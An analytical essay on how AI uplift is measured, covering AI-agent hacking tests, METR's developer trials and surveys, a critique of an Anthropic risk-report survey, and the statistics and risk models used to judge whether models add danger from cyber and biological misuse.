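Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports a comparison by Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, of 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' overall but 1.69 times among the top 5%, and the best human team beat the best AI team. This fits the idea that skilled people have less to gain from AI. But the teams were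 not randomly assigned to use AI, and people who can set up an agent may be better hackers to begin with.

AISI also tests models without human users. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, rates a model by the length of the hacking tasks it can complete 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need, which AISI measured for over a third of the tasks and estimated for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks at that rate. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview then solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt, so AISI could no longer measure the model's limit with these tasks.

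The experts' time is a kind of no-AI baseline for estimating how much skilled labor a model could replace, but it doesn't show how many more people could carry out an attack.

AISI's more realistic tests are simulated company networks in which the model must carry out a long series of steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one network in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. A 30% success rate is more worrying for an agent than for a person because running an agent again costs little. Five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success.

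However, nobody was defending these networks, and the model started with access to them. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and ruin the next one. Sperisen and colleagues think future tests will probably need active defenders, and AISI is adding defenses to its own tests. The results will be harder to compare because they will depend on how good the defenders are.

### METR's trials with programmers

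AI companies also treat faster research and programming as a risk, since models that speed up the development of their successors could leave less time to make those successors safe. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic describes its threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed this threshold, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. Mythos Preview had improved faster than the previous trend, which Anthropic attributed to causes other than AI doing research.

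The best-known trial of AI in programming found that it slowed developers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers for METR and paid them $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether AI could be used on each task, so access to AI couldn't influence which tasks counted. When allowed AI, developers could use any tool or none, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

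The researchers measured the change in average completion time:

- S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

S was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. Before starting, the developers expected the task to take 76 minutes with AI, and after finishing, they thought it had taken 80. Economists had predicted 61 minutes, and machine-learning experts had predicted 62.

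The developers' mistake is more surprising because they had recorded the times behind the 19% figure themselves, task by task. They could report how long a task had taken, but they misjudged how long it would have taken under the other condition.

The finding applies to experts working on code they knew very well, with tools from early 2025. Fewer than half of these experts had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. They warn against concluding that AI slows programmers in general.

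METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect on how long tasks took.

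METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because more developers now refused to work without AI. Some declined to join the trial because it assigned about half of their tasks to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusal more common. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

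Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and two tasks that take 20 hours each without AI and two with it. Over all ten tasks, AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the measured saving is 10%.

During the trial, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks selection by developer and by task probably makes its estimates a lower bound on the true speedup.

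The trials therefore don't provide a reliable current figure. METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. Those data also predate the agents of late 2026. The 2025 slowdown is still a sound result for its setting, but it isn't evidence that AI slows experienced programmers today.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which researchers choose the tasks. Developers then couldn't withhold the tasks AI does best, but the tasks might not resemble ordinary work. METR could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more developers to detect the same effect.

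### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys avoid these problems because nobody has to give up AI. They are also quick enough for a developer to run before each release. In 2025, Anthropic employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive with it. When 16 employees were asked about Claude Opus 4.6, their median estimate was a 100% boost. The technology news site The Decoder reports that 130 employees were asked about Mythos Preview, and their median estimate was four times their output without AI.

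Anthropic thinks the true gain from Mythos Preview is somewhat lower than fourfold, and cites METR's finding that developers overestimate the benefits of AI. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code as before coding agents, but the company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Even an accurate fourfold estimate wouldn't show what had quadrupled. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.6 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, criticizes Anthropic for not making clear what its figure means. The post still considers surveys of staff and managers one of the best available ways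 to track how much AI speeds up work at AI companies, especially with models the public can't use.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful the person's work had become. Using AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, for example, is a large gain in speed, but it adds little value if the chart wasn't worth two days' work. The median speed estimate was 3×, while the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4× to 2×.

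METR doubts the size of these gains too. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so people with strong feelings about AI may be overrepresented.

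The results of the trials and surveys look more different when they are on one scale. Here 1× means no change, and the trial figures convert time saved into speed, so that 18% less time becomes 1.22×:

| People and period | Method | What it measured | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | Randomized trial | Speed | 0.84× |
| 10 returning developers, from August 2025 | Randomized trial | Speed | 1.22× |
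| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | Randomized trial | Speed | 1.04× |
| Anthropic staff, 2025 | Survey | Productivity | 1.5× |
| 16 Anthropic staff, early 2026 | Survey | Productivity | 2× |
| 130 Anthropic staff, March 2026 | Survey | Output | 4× |
| 349 technical workers, early 2026 | Survey | Speed | 3× |
| 349 technical workers, early 2026 | Survey | Value | 1.4× to 2× |

Overestimation is only one possible reason for the gap. The surveys mostly cover newer models, and the people who gain most from AI are the most likely to be missing from METR's second trial. The true figure for early 2026 could lie between the two sets of results, but the table can't show where.

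### METR's review of Anthropic's survey

Anthropic used the survey of 16 employees to estimate productivity and also as the main evidence in its February *Risk Report* that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

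The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Even if all 16 employees had chosen "Unlikely", Anthropic couldn't have concluded that the risk was very low. METR recommends adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's introduction described it as a main input for ruling the higher risk level in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Five employees at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the employees whose answers were reassuring. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but following up with only those five could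 move answers only toward lower risk.

Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR treated this as a significant problem in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it.

METR also objected to the question itself, because AI could speed up progress enormously without replacing every researcher. It could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research.

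METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but allowed it without redactions.

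### How far to trust self-reported uplift

There is no reason to expect survey respondents to overestimate their speedup by the same factor in every study. Developers in METR's first trial thought they were working at 1.25× speed when the true figure was 0.84×, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the Mythos Preview estimate of 4× by 1.5 would give 2.7×, but that factor comes from 16 people using different tools.

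People's assessments of AI can be too low as well as too high. Participants in the university hacking competition thought less of AI after using it, although agents outperformed most of the human teams. People asked about their own productivity tend to overstate AI's benefit, but the wording of Anthropic's survey may have encouraged staff to understate what Opus 4.6 could do.

Self-reports are more useful when people describe something they observed, such as how long a task took or which steps the AI did. METR also suggests asking managers, who can compare the work of several people, and surveying the same people repeatedly to see whether their forecasts come true. Researchers would still need to run an occasional trial to check the results of these methods.

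The experts who rated Claude Mythos 5.1's uplift for Anthropic had a harder judgment to make than METR's developers, who thought AI had sped up their own familiar work when it had slowed them down.

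## Reading the statistics: small trials, null results and ratios

A controlled trial doesn't rely on guesses about what people would have done without AI, but most uplift trials are small enough for chance to hide a real effect. "No significant uplift" can therefore mean either that the data show any uplift is small, or that there are too few data to tell a large uplift from none.

A significance test starts by assuming that AI makes no difference. The P-value is how often chance alone would then produce a result at least as favorable to AI as the observed one. By convention, researchers call a result significant if P is below 0.05. A higher P-value means that chance could plausibly explain the result, not that AI had no effect.

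### How Active Site's trial lost its power

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It depends on the number of participants and, for success-or-failure outcomes, on how many people succeed without AI.

From pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of novices would complete the three core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. They needed about 75 people per group to detect a gap that large with 90% power. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted lower rates, 12% without AI and 27% with it, which by the usual formula would have required about 115 people per group. In the trial, only 6.6% of the control group completed the tasks.

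At that baseline, Hong and colleagues calculate that they had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. A reader can convert an odds ratio (OR) into a risk ratio (RR) if the success rate without AI, p₀, is known:

- RR = OR / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × OR)

With a baseline success rate (p₀) of 6.6%, an odds ratio of 2 raises the success rate to about 12.3%, or 1.9 times the baseline. If AI had helped that much, the trial would have missed the effect almost two times in three. An odds ratio of 3 raises the success rate to 17.4%, and the trial would have missed that effect about a quarter of the time. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 90% power would take about 350 people per group.

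Low power also distorts positive results. Five people in the control group succeeded, so at least 13 of the 77 people with AI would have had to succeed for the result to be significant, a risk ratio of about 2.6. If AI had truly raised the success rate 1.9-fold, the result could have been significant only if luck had exaggerated the effect. A striking result from a small trial is therefore likely to shrink when someone repeats the trial.

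### What an interval rules out

A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For a null result, its ends are more informative than the estimate in the middle. Active Site's main result was a risk ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The upper end is evidence against AI having made these novices five times as likely to succeed, but not against it having doubled their chances.

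Expressed as a risk difference, the same result is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9, so AI might have added up to about seven successes per hundred people. Multiplying the upper ratio, 2.62, by the observed baseline of 6.6% overstates the possible gain. It gives about 11 points, well outside the interval for the difference, because the higher ratios are plausible mainly if the true baseline is lower than 6.6%. For example, true rates of 4% and 10% would give a ratio of 2.5 but a difference of only 6 points.

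When nobody succeeds, there is a simple way to find the upper limit. If the true success rate is p, the chance that all n people fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the data don't rule out:

- upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for larger groups

If none of 10 people succeed, the true success rate could be as high as 26%, compared with 3% if none of 100 succeed. In the exercise where ten biologists used Claude Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic agent, outside experts found no plan that was both likely to succeed and largely due to the model. That result alone can't rule out that one in four such biologists would produce such a plan.

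Romero-Severson and colleagues suggested a minimum of 100 people with AI, based on an attacker who has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure and so makes about 100 attempts on average. By the formula above, a trial needs about 300 people for a 95% chance of at least one success when the success rate is 1%.

### Ratios when almost nobody succeeds without AI

A ratio becomes unstable when the baseline is close to zero. Suppose that 4 of 50 people succeed with AI. The risk ratio is 2 if 2 of 50 succeed without it, 4 if only 1 does, and infinite if nobody does. The difference in success rates changes much less, from 4 to 6 to 8 percentage points. When the control group has only a few successes, readers should look at the counts and the difference before the ratio.

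A trial can detect uplift well even when nobody succeeds without AI. If AI made no difference and the two groups were the same size, five successes would all fall in the AI group only about one time in 32, so five against none is significant by the usual cutoff. This supports Romero-Severson and colleagues' preference for tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI. But if AI raises the success rate from zero to 5%, a trial needs about 100 people in the AI group to get five successes on average.

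### How dropouts and the choice of test move a P-value

In Active Site's trial, the P-value for growing cells was 0.059 for everyone and 0.025 for the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The lower P-value is probably not stronger evidence, because the AI group led by 11 people in both analyses. Among everyone, 53 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without it. Among those who attended regularly, the counts were 51 of 64 and 40 of 64. The second analysis leaves out 25 people, 21 of whom had failed at the task. Because the groups were smaller, the same lead produced a gap of 17.2 percentage points instead of 13.6.

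Excluding dropouts can also create an effect where none exists. Suppose AI has no effect and 50 of 100 people in each group would succeed, but 20 people who would have failed quit the AI group. Among those who remain, the success rate is 62.5% with AI and 50% without it. The main analysis should normally avoid this error by counting everyone in their randomly assigned group.

The choice of test also affects the P-value. Hong and colleagues first registered a z-test but, before they knew who was in which group, replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable when successes are rare. For growing cells, where successes were common, the simplest form of the z-test gives a P-value of about 0.04, which is below the cutoff, while Fisher's exact test gives one above it. Both tests were one-sided, so they could detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test, which can also detect harm,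 would roughly double the P-values. Whichever test is used, the evidence that AI helped people grow cells is suggestive but inconclusive.

### What pooling added

When few people succeed at a task, Hong and colleagues' pooled model moves its estimate for that task toward the average effect across the others. This raised the estimated risk ratio for the three core tasks from 0.79 to 1.32 and narrowed the range from 0.24–2.62 to 0.69–2.35, which still includes both no effect and a doubling. The model also gives a 77.8% probability that AI helped with the core tasks, but that includes the chance that the benefit was tiny.

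The extra precision depends on assuming that AI has similar effects on different tasks. If, as the transcripts suggest, the models explained cell culture well but gave bad advice about DNA, the average effect may not be accurate for either task.

An analysis devised after researchers have seen the results, like this one, is weaker evidence than one planned in advance. There are usually several reasonable ways to analyze a trial, and people who have seen the data can unintentionally favor the one with the most interesting result. If researchers run five independent analyses of data in which there is no effect, there is a 23% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level.

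Hong and colleagues took some precautions against this. They tried four versions of the model, chose the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting, and reported that all four gave broadly similar pooled estimates. The pooled estimate is therefore useful evidence, and they could test it properly by registering the same model before repeating the trial.

### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

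The statistical dispute about OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 is over whether the company set too strict a cutoff for significance. OpenAI scored experts and students separately on five measures in each of five tasks, which allows 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 92%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the cutoff by the number of comparisons, which for 50 comparisons would lower it from 0.05 to 0.001.

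OpenAI found no significant differences after this kind of correction. But it added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that measure and so had not needed to correct for multiple comparisons.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this footnote undermined the reassuring conclusion. In his view, the correction is meant for researchers who search through many unrelated results without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and needed only one test to answer it. He thought the company had probably made an honest mistake that understated the risk. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes the correction as the core of the public criticism, but thinks "mild uplift" may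 itself be an overstatement, because the trial tested access to information rather than the making of a threat.

Marcus is right that a single test of overall accuracy would have answered the main question better than dozens of tests corrected for multiple comparisons. But that test is fully convincing only if researchers choose it before seeing the data, because someone else could have considered completeness just as obvious a choice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends naming one main outcome in advance, which would have prevented most of the dispute.

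Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He points out that more experts reached OpenAI's level of concern with GPT-4 on all five tasks, and compares this to flipping five coins and getting all tails, a chance of 1 in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to contain better biologists, it could have led on every task. He also notes that experts with GPT-4 were four times as likely to succeed at one task, but the counts were 4 of 25 against 1 of 25, and the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33. Marcus himself asks for a larger group of experts and a single registered test.

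He also objects that failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove there is none. The objection applies to OpenAI's phrase "at most a mild uplift", which is a claim about the upper end of the confidence interval. The experts' average gain in accuracy was 0.88 points out of 10. If their average scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the interval would run from about 0 to 1.7 points. A reader would then have to decide whether a gain of 1.7 points is still mild.

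OpenAI conceded much of this in its own discussion, where it wrote that standard methods aim to prevent false positives, but that a false negative may be far more harmful in a test of model risk. The two sides therefore agree that avoiding false alarms shouldn't be the main concern in a safety test, though they disagree about how reassuring OpenAI's result was.

### How strict should a safety test be?

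A stricter cutoff reduces false alarms but misses more real effects. The table shows this trade-off for a trial with 25 people per group and a fairly large true effect of 0.7 standard deviations. It treats every cutoff as one-sided.

| Cutoff for P | Where the cutoff comes from | False alarms if AI has no effect | Misses if AI has this effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | A test designed to avoid misses | 20% | 5% |
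| 0.05 | The usual convention | 5% | 20% |
| 0.005 | The 2026 guidelines, or a correction for 10 comparisons | 0.5% | 54% |
| 0.001 | A correction for 50 comparisons | 0.1% | 73% |

*Principles and Guidelines* calls for a p-value cutoff of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because early false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. It would allow a looser cutoff for direct replications and for very large registered trials. It also suggests planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate is available. Detecting effects of that size at the 0.005 cutoff, with 80% power and a two-sided test, takes roughly 170 to 300 people per group. The median trial that RAND's interviewees discussed had 110 participants in total.

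The strict cutoff of 0.005 suits a company's claim that its product makes people more productive, since customers lose money if the claim is false. It is too strict for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because a P-value of 0.02 for help with a weapons task is a reason for concern even though it misses the cutoff. The guidelines state that a non-significant result doesn't imply the absence of an effect, so they don't support treating such a result as reassurance.

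Romero-Severson and colleagues have a good case for preferring detailed description to significance tests in a trial as small as theirs. Three of the five people without AI finished within two attempts, so no result in the AI group could have been significant. Even if all five people with AI had finished, the P-value would have been 0.22.

They argue more broadly that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from uplift studies. But a developer has to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to apply. Descriptions of participants' mistakes can help the developer choose safeguards, but they don't show how large the uplift could be.

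### Testing against a tolerable limit

Researchers can instead choose the largest uplift they would tolerate before the trial begins, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Medical researchers use this approach to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests considering a related method, equivalence testing, for claims of little or no effect.

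The table applies both approaches to five invented trials, with a tolerable risk ratio of 2:

| Risk ratio (95% interval) | Ordinary test | Test against a limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (0.3–3.5) | Not significant | Undecided |
| 1.1 (0.8–1.5) | Not significant | Larger uplift excluded |
| 1.4 (1.1–1.8) | Significant | Larger uplift excluded |
| 1.6 (1.1–2.4) | Significant | Undecided |
| 3.2 (2.2–4.6) | Significant | Limit exceeded |

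An ordinary test gives the same result for the first two trials, but only the second is reassuring. The third trial found a real uplift, which the researchers had decided they could tolerate.

The interval for Active Site's main result ends at a ratio of 2.62, so it would exclude a limit of 3 but not a limit of 2. Expressed as a difference, the result would exclude a limit of 10 percentage points but not 5. Hong and colleagues did not set a limit in advance, and a developer who chose 3 now would learn nothing from passing the test, because the interval is already known to end below 3.

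Zhang and colleagues found an odds ratio of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) for novices answering biology questions. At a baseline of 5%, that interval corresponds to risk ratios of about 2.4 to 5.3, all above a limit of 2. The result applies only to answering questions and doing computer tasks.

Reporting an upper limit on uplift gives a developer a reason to recruit more people, because a small trial produces a wide interval that can't rule out a large uplift. An ordinary significance test doesn't give them that reason, since they can run a trial too small to detect much and report that it found no significant uplift. If the success rate were 6.6% both with and without AI, a trial would need about 105 people per group for a 90% chance of ruling out a rise of 10 percentage points, and about 420 per group for a rise of 5 points.

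The approach also avoids the dispute over corrections. If a developer may call a model safe only when the data rule out excessive uplift on every task, adding tasks makes false reassurance less likely, so the developer doesn't need a stricter cutoff for each one.

However, an interval accounts only for chance. If control participants secretly use AI, or the people given AI use it badly, the interval shifts toward no effect, so a careless trial can rule out a real uplift. Developers also have to justify the limit itself. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was not yet clear what level of increased access to information would be dangerous. Without an answer, researchers can calculate that GPT-4 added less than two points on a ten-point scale, but they can't say whether two points would be tolerable.

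## From a trial result to the risk of harm

A safety policy has to limit harm, so how much uplift is tolerable depends on how much harm it would add. A trial can measure whether AI makes people better at a task, but harm also depends on how many people attempt an attack and how much damage a successful one does.

### Attempts, success and damage

For one type of attack, risk analysts commonly estimate a year's expected harm by multiplying three quantities:

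- expected harm = N × P × D

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average damage from a success. The harm that AI adds is the result with AI (marked 1) minus the result without it (marked 0):

- added harm = N₁P₁D₁ − N₀P₀D₀

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this equation to each type of attack it considers, then adds up the results to put different companies' thresholds on one scale.

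Suppose that without AI there are two attempts a year, each with a 0.4% chance of success, and that a success kills 1,000 people on average. The expected harm is 8 deaths a year. If AI doubles the chance of success and changes nothing else, it adds 8 deaths a year. If it also raises the number of attempts to three and the deaths per success to 1,200, it adds almost 21 instead of 8. Even a perfect trial of the chance of success would find the same doubling in both cases.

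Real trials don't fully measure even P, because they cover only some of the steps in an attack and measure success after a fixed amount of work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of how a developer could argue that a model is safe, treats the chance of success as a curve p(t), where t is the time an attacker spends. It then averages the curve over the time that different attackers would spend. Active Site's trial provides one point on the curve with AI and one on the curve without it, both at 156 hours. The two curves could be close together there and far apart after a year of work.

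In this model, safeguards protect people by taking up attackers' time. If a chatbot saves someone 100 hours but getting past its safeguards takes 120, the chatbot gives no uplift. The document lists the model's assumptions, including that the number of attempts stays fixed and that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes, and states that some are false.

A risk estimate can also change without new evidence about uplift. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that the company had discovered that about 50,000 contractors could use its models with the biological filters switched off. The models' capabilities had not changed, but the original assessment had assumed that fewer people could use them without filters.

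For hacking, researchers can check N, P and D against records, because criminals attack computer systems every day. Even so, one estimate of the yearly damage that Anterola and colleagues use ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They conclude that nobody can observe any of the three quantities for sophisticated biological attacks, because there are almost no cases. An estimate of the biological harm AI adds is therefore an expert judgment broken into parts, and a trial can improve only one of them.

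### A chain of steps

If an attack requires several steps in a row, P is the product of the chances of completing each one. Suppose there are four independent steps with success rates of 50%, 40%, 20% and 10%. The chance of completing all four is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.4%.

| What AI does | Chance of completing all four steps | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4% | 1× |
| Doubles the chance at any one step | 0.8% | 2× |
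| Makes every step 1.4 times as likely | 1.5% | 3.8× |
| Makes the 50% step certain | 0.8% | 2× |
| Makes the 10% step certain | 4% | 10× |

Modest help at every step can therefore matter more than a doubling at one step. A small trial of a single step could easily miss a 1.4-fold effect, but the same effect at every step would nearly quadruple the chance of success. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about a biological design model, cites a mathematical argument by Sandberg and Nelson for a similar conclusion. Under their assumptions about attackers, making several steps easier raises the chance of success because it effectively shortens the chain.

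The last two rows show why it matters which step AI helps with. AI can at most double the chance of success at a step that half of people already complete, but it can multiply the chance at the hardest step by ten. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that finding information is usually an early step, so a large uplift there may leave the likelihood of an attack low. It recommends studying the whole chain, including access to materials, skills and laboratories. Its review of the evidence predates the 2026 trials, but this argument doesn't depend on how good the models were.

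If AI can't help with one hard step, its help with the others may add little to the overall chance of success. Suppose the last step succeeds 0.1% of the time instead of 10%, and AI can't change that. Even if AI made the other three steps certain to succeed, the overall success rate would rise only from 0.004% to 0.1%. That is a 25-fold uplift, but it adds less than one success per thousand attempts.

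Anterola and colleagues think physical work and hands-on skill still limit biological attacks, but that laboratory automation and AI design tools are weakening those limits. They also found no test that directly measures how much AI helps with delivering a weapon, so the evidence is thinnest for one of the steps whose difficulty is a reason to think the risk is low.

### When the steps aren't independent

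Success rates for a series of steps can be multiplied only if each rate is measured among people who completed all the earlier steps. Multiplying the separate success rates for Active Site's three core tasks would predict that 1.2% of people finish all three without AI and 2.0% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The tasks weren't independent, so multiplying counts some failures more than once.

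In the four-step example, suppose that everyone who can do the hardest step can also do the other three. The overall success rate is then 10%, not 0.4%. The gains from AI at each step also no longer multiply together. If AI makes success at every step 1.4 times as likely and the same pattern holds, the overall rate rises to 14%, which is 1.4 times the original rate instead of 3.8 times.

Attackers can also try again. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's September threat report, describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. A test launch apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Suppose an attacker can try each of the four steps up to five times, and that each try is independent:

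| | One try per step | Up to five tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.4% | 25% |
| With AI (each try 1.4 times as likely to succeed) | 1.5% | 42% |
| Risk ratio | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Risk difference | 1.1 points | 17 points |

Retrying makes the ratio smaller and the added danger much larger. A real attacker probably wouldn't get five independent tries, because someone who misunderstands a step may repeat the same mistake, and some failures use up scarce materials or attract the police. Even so, a high ratio in a one-attempt trial could mean less danger than a low ratio in a long trial.

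Hiring help has a similar effect. If an attacker has a 10% chance of doing the hardest step alone and a 30% chance of finding someone who can do it, the chance of getting past that step is 37%. If AI doubles the attacker's own chance to 20%, the overall chance rises only to 44%. Anterola and colleagues point out that some stages of a biological attack also have several routes, so an analysis that considers only one route per stage underestimates the risk.

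### How many people try

AI could also change the number of attempts, which a trial can't measure. The "onboarding" help that Aguirre and colleagues describe might draw in more people, and AI agents can let one hacker make many more attempts. But some people may avoid asking a chatbot for help because the company could report them, and others may give up after bad advice.

If AI attracts less able attackers, the average success rate can fall while the danger grows. Suppose AI doubles the chance of success for the two people who would have tried anyway, from 0.4% to 0.8%, and also attracts eight novices with a 0.1% chance each. The average success rate falls to 0.24%, but the expected number of successes triples.

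*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of hacking attacks that separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes. The researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate AI's effect in one of the models, and used language models as simulated experts to cover all nine. In seven of the models, the AI of the time increased the total risk. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the models. The human experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. The greatest uncertainty was therefore about quantities that uplift trials don't measure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

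The contractors who used Claude without filters provide a little evidence about how often people seek dangerous help. Anthropic used a model to search about 133 million exchanges, and its staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that didn't come from its own teams or from deliberate safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Even if the search missed nothing, zero cases among 50,000 people is compatible with a true rate of about 6 in 100,000, or 6,000 people among 100 million users. Paid contractors may also behave differently from the general public, so the search doesn't establish that attempts are rare.

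### Routes and models that nobody tested

An attacker can choose among many routes to harm, but a trial usually tests only one. Suppose there are five routes, each with a 0.4% chance of success, and AI raises the chance on one of them to 4%. Researchers who pick a route at random have a four-in-five chance of finding no uplift. Attackers who pick at random succeed 2.8 times as often as before, and those who know which route AI helps with succeed ten times as often. A trial that finds no uplift on one route therefore doesn't rule out uplift on the others, though a large uplift on any single route is enough to show a danger.

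Active Site's trial directly tested only whether AI let novices do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. In his post for METR, Righetti considers it informative about other threats too, such as expert teams making new kinds of weapon, because models that do well in one area of biology tend to do well in others. That reasoning is reasonable for judging what models know, but uplift also depends on the task and the user. For example, Zhang and colleagues found a large uplift among novices on computer tasks, using models from the same period as the trial.

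The result also can't set an upper limit on the uplift from later models. Collecting more data on mid-2025 models would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't measure newer ones. Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running. Rodriguez and colleagues later found that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that had misled participants. Righetti calls the trial a "mid-2025 snapshot" and proposes running new ones about every six months.

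### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the Active Site results before they were known. The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports their predictions.

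| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they underestimated how hard their everyday skills are for a beginner. But their median forecasts with and without AI differed by only 10 percentage points, close to the superforecasters' 8, so they were much worse at predicting novices' ability than at predicting the effect of AI.

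The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs, according to Parry and colleagues, who nevertheless write that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly.

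This change is small compared with the original disagreement. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but people had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not fully explain the narrowing.

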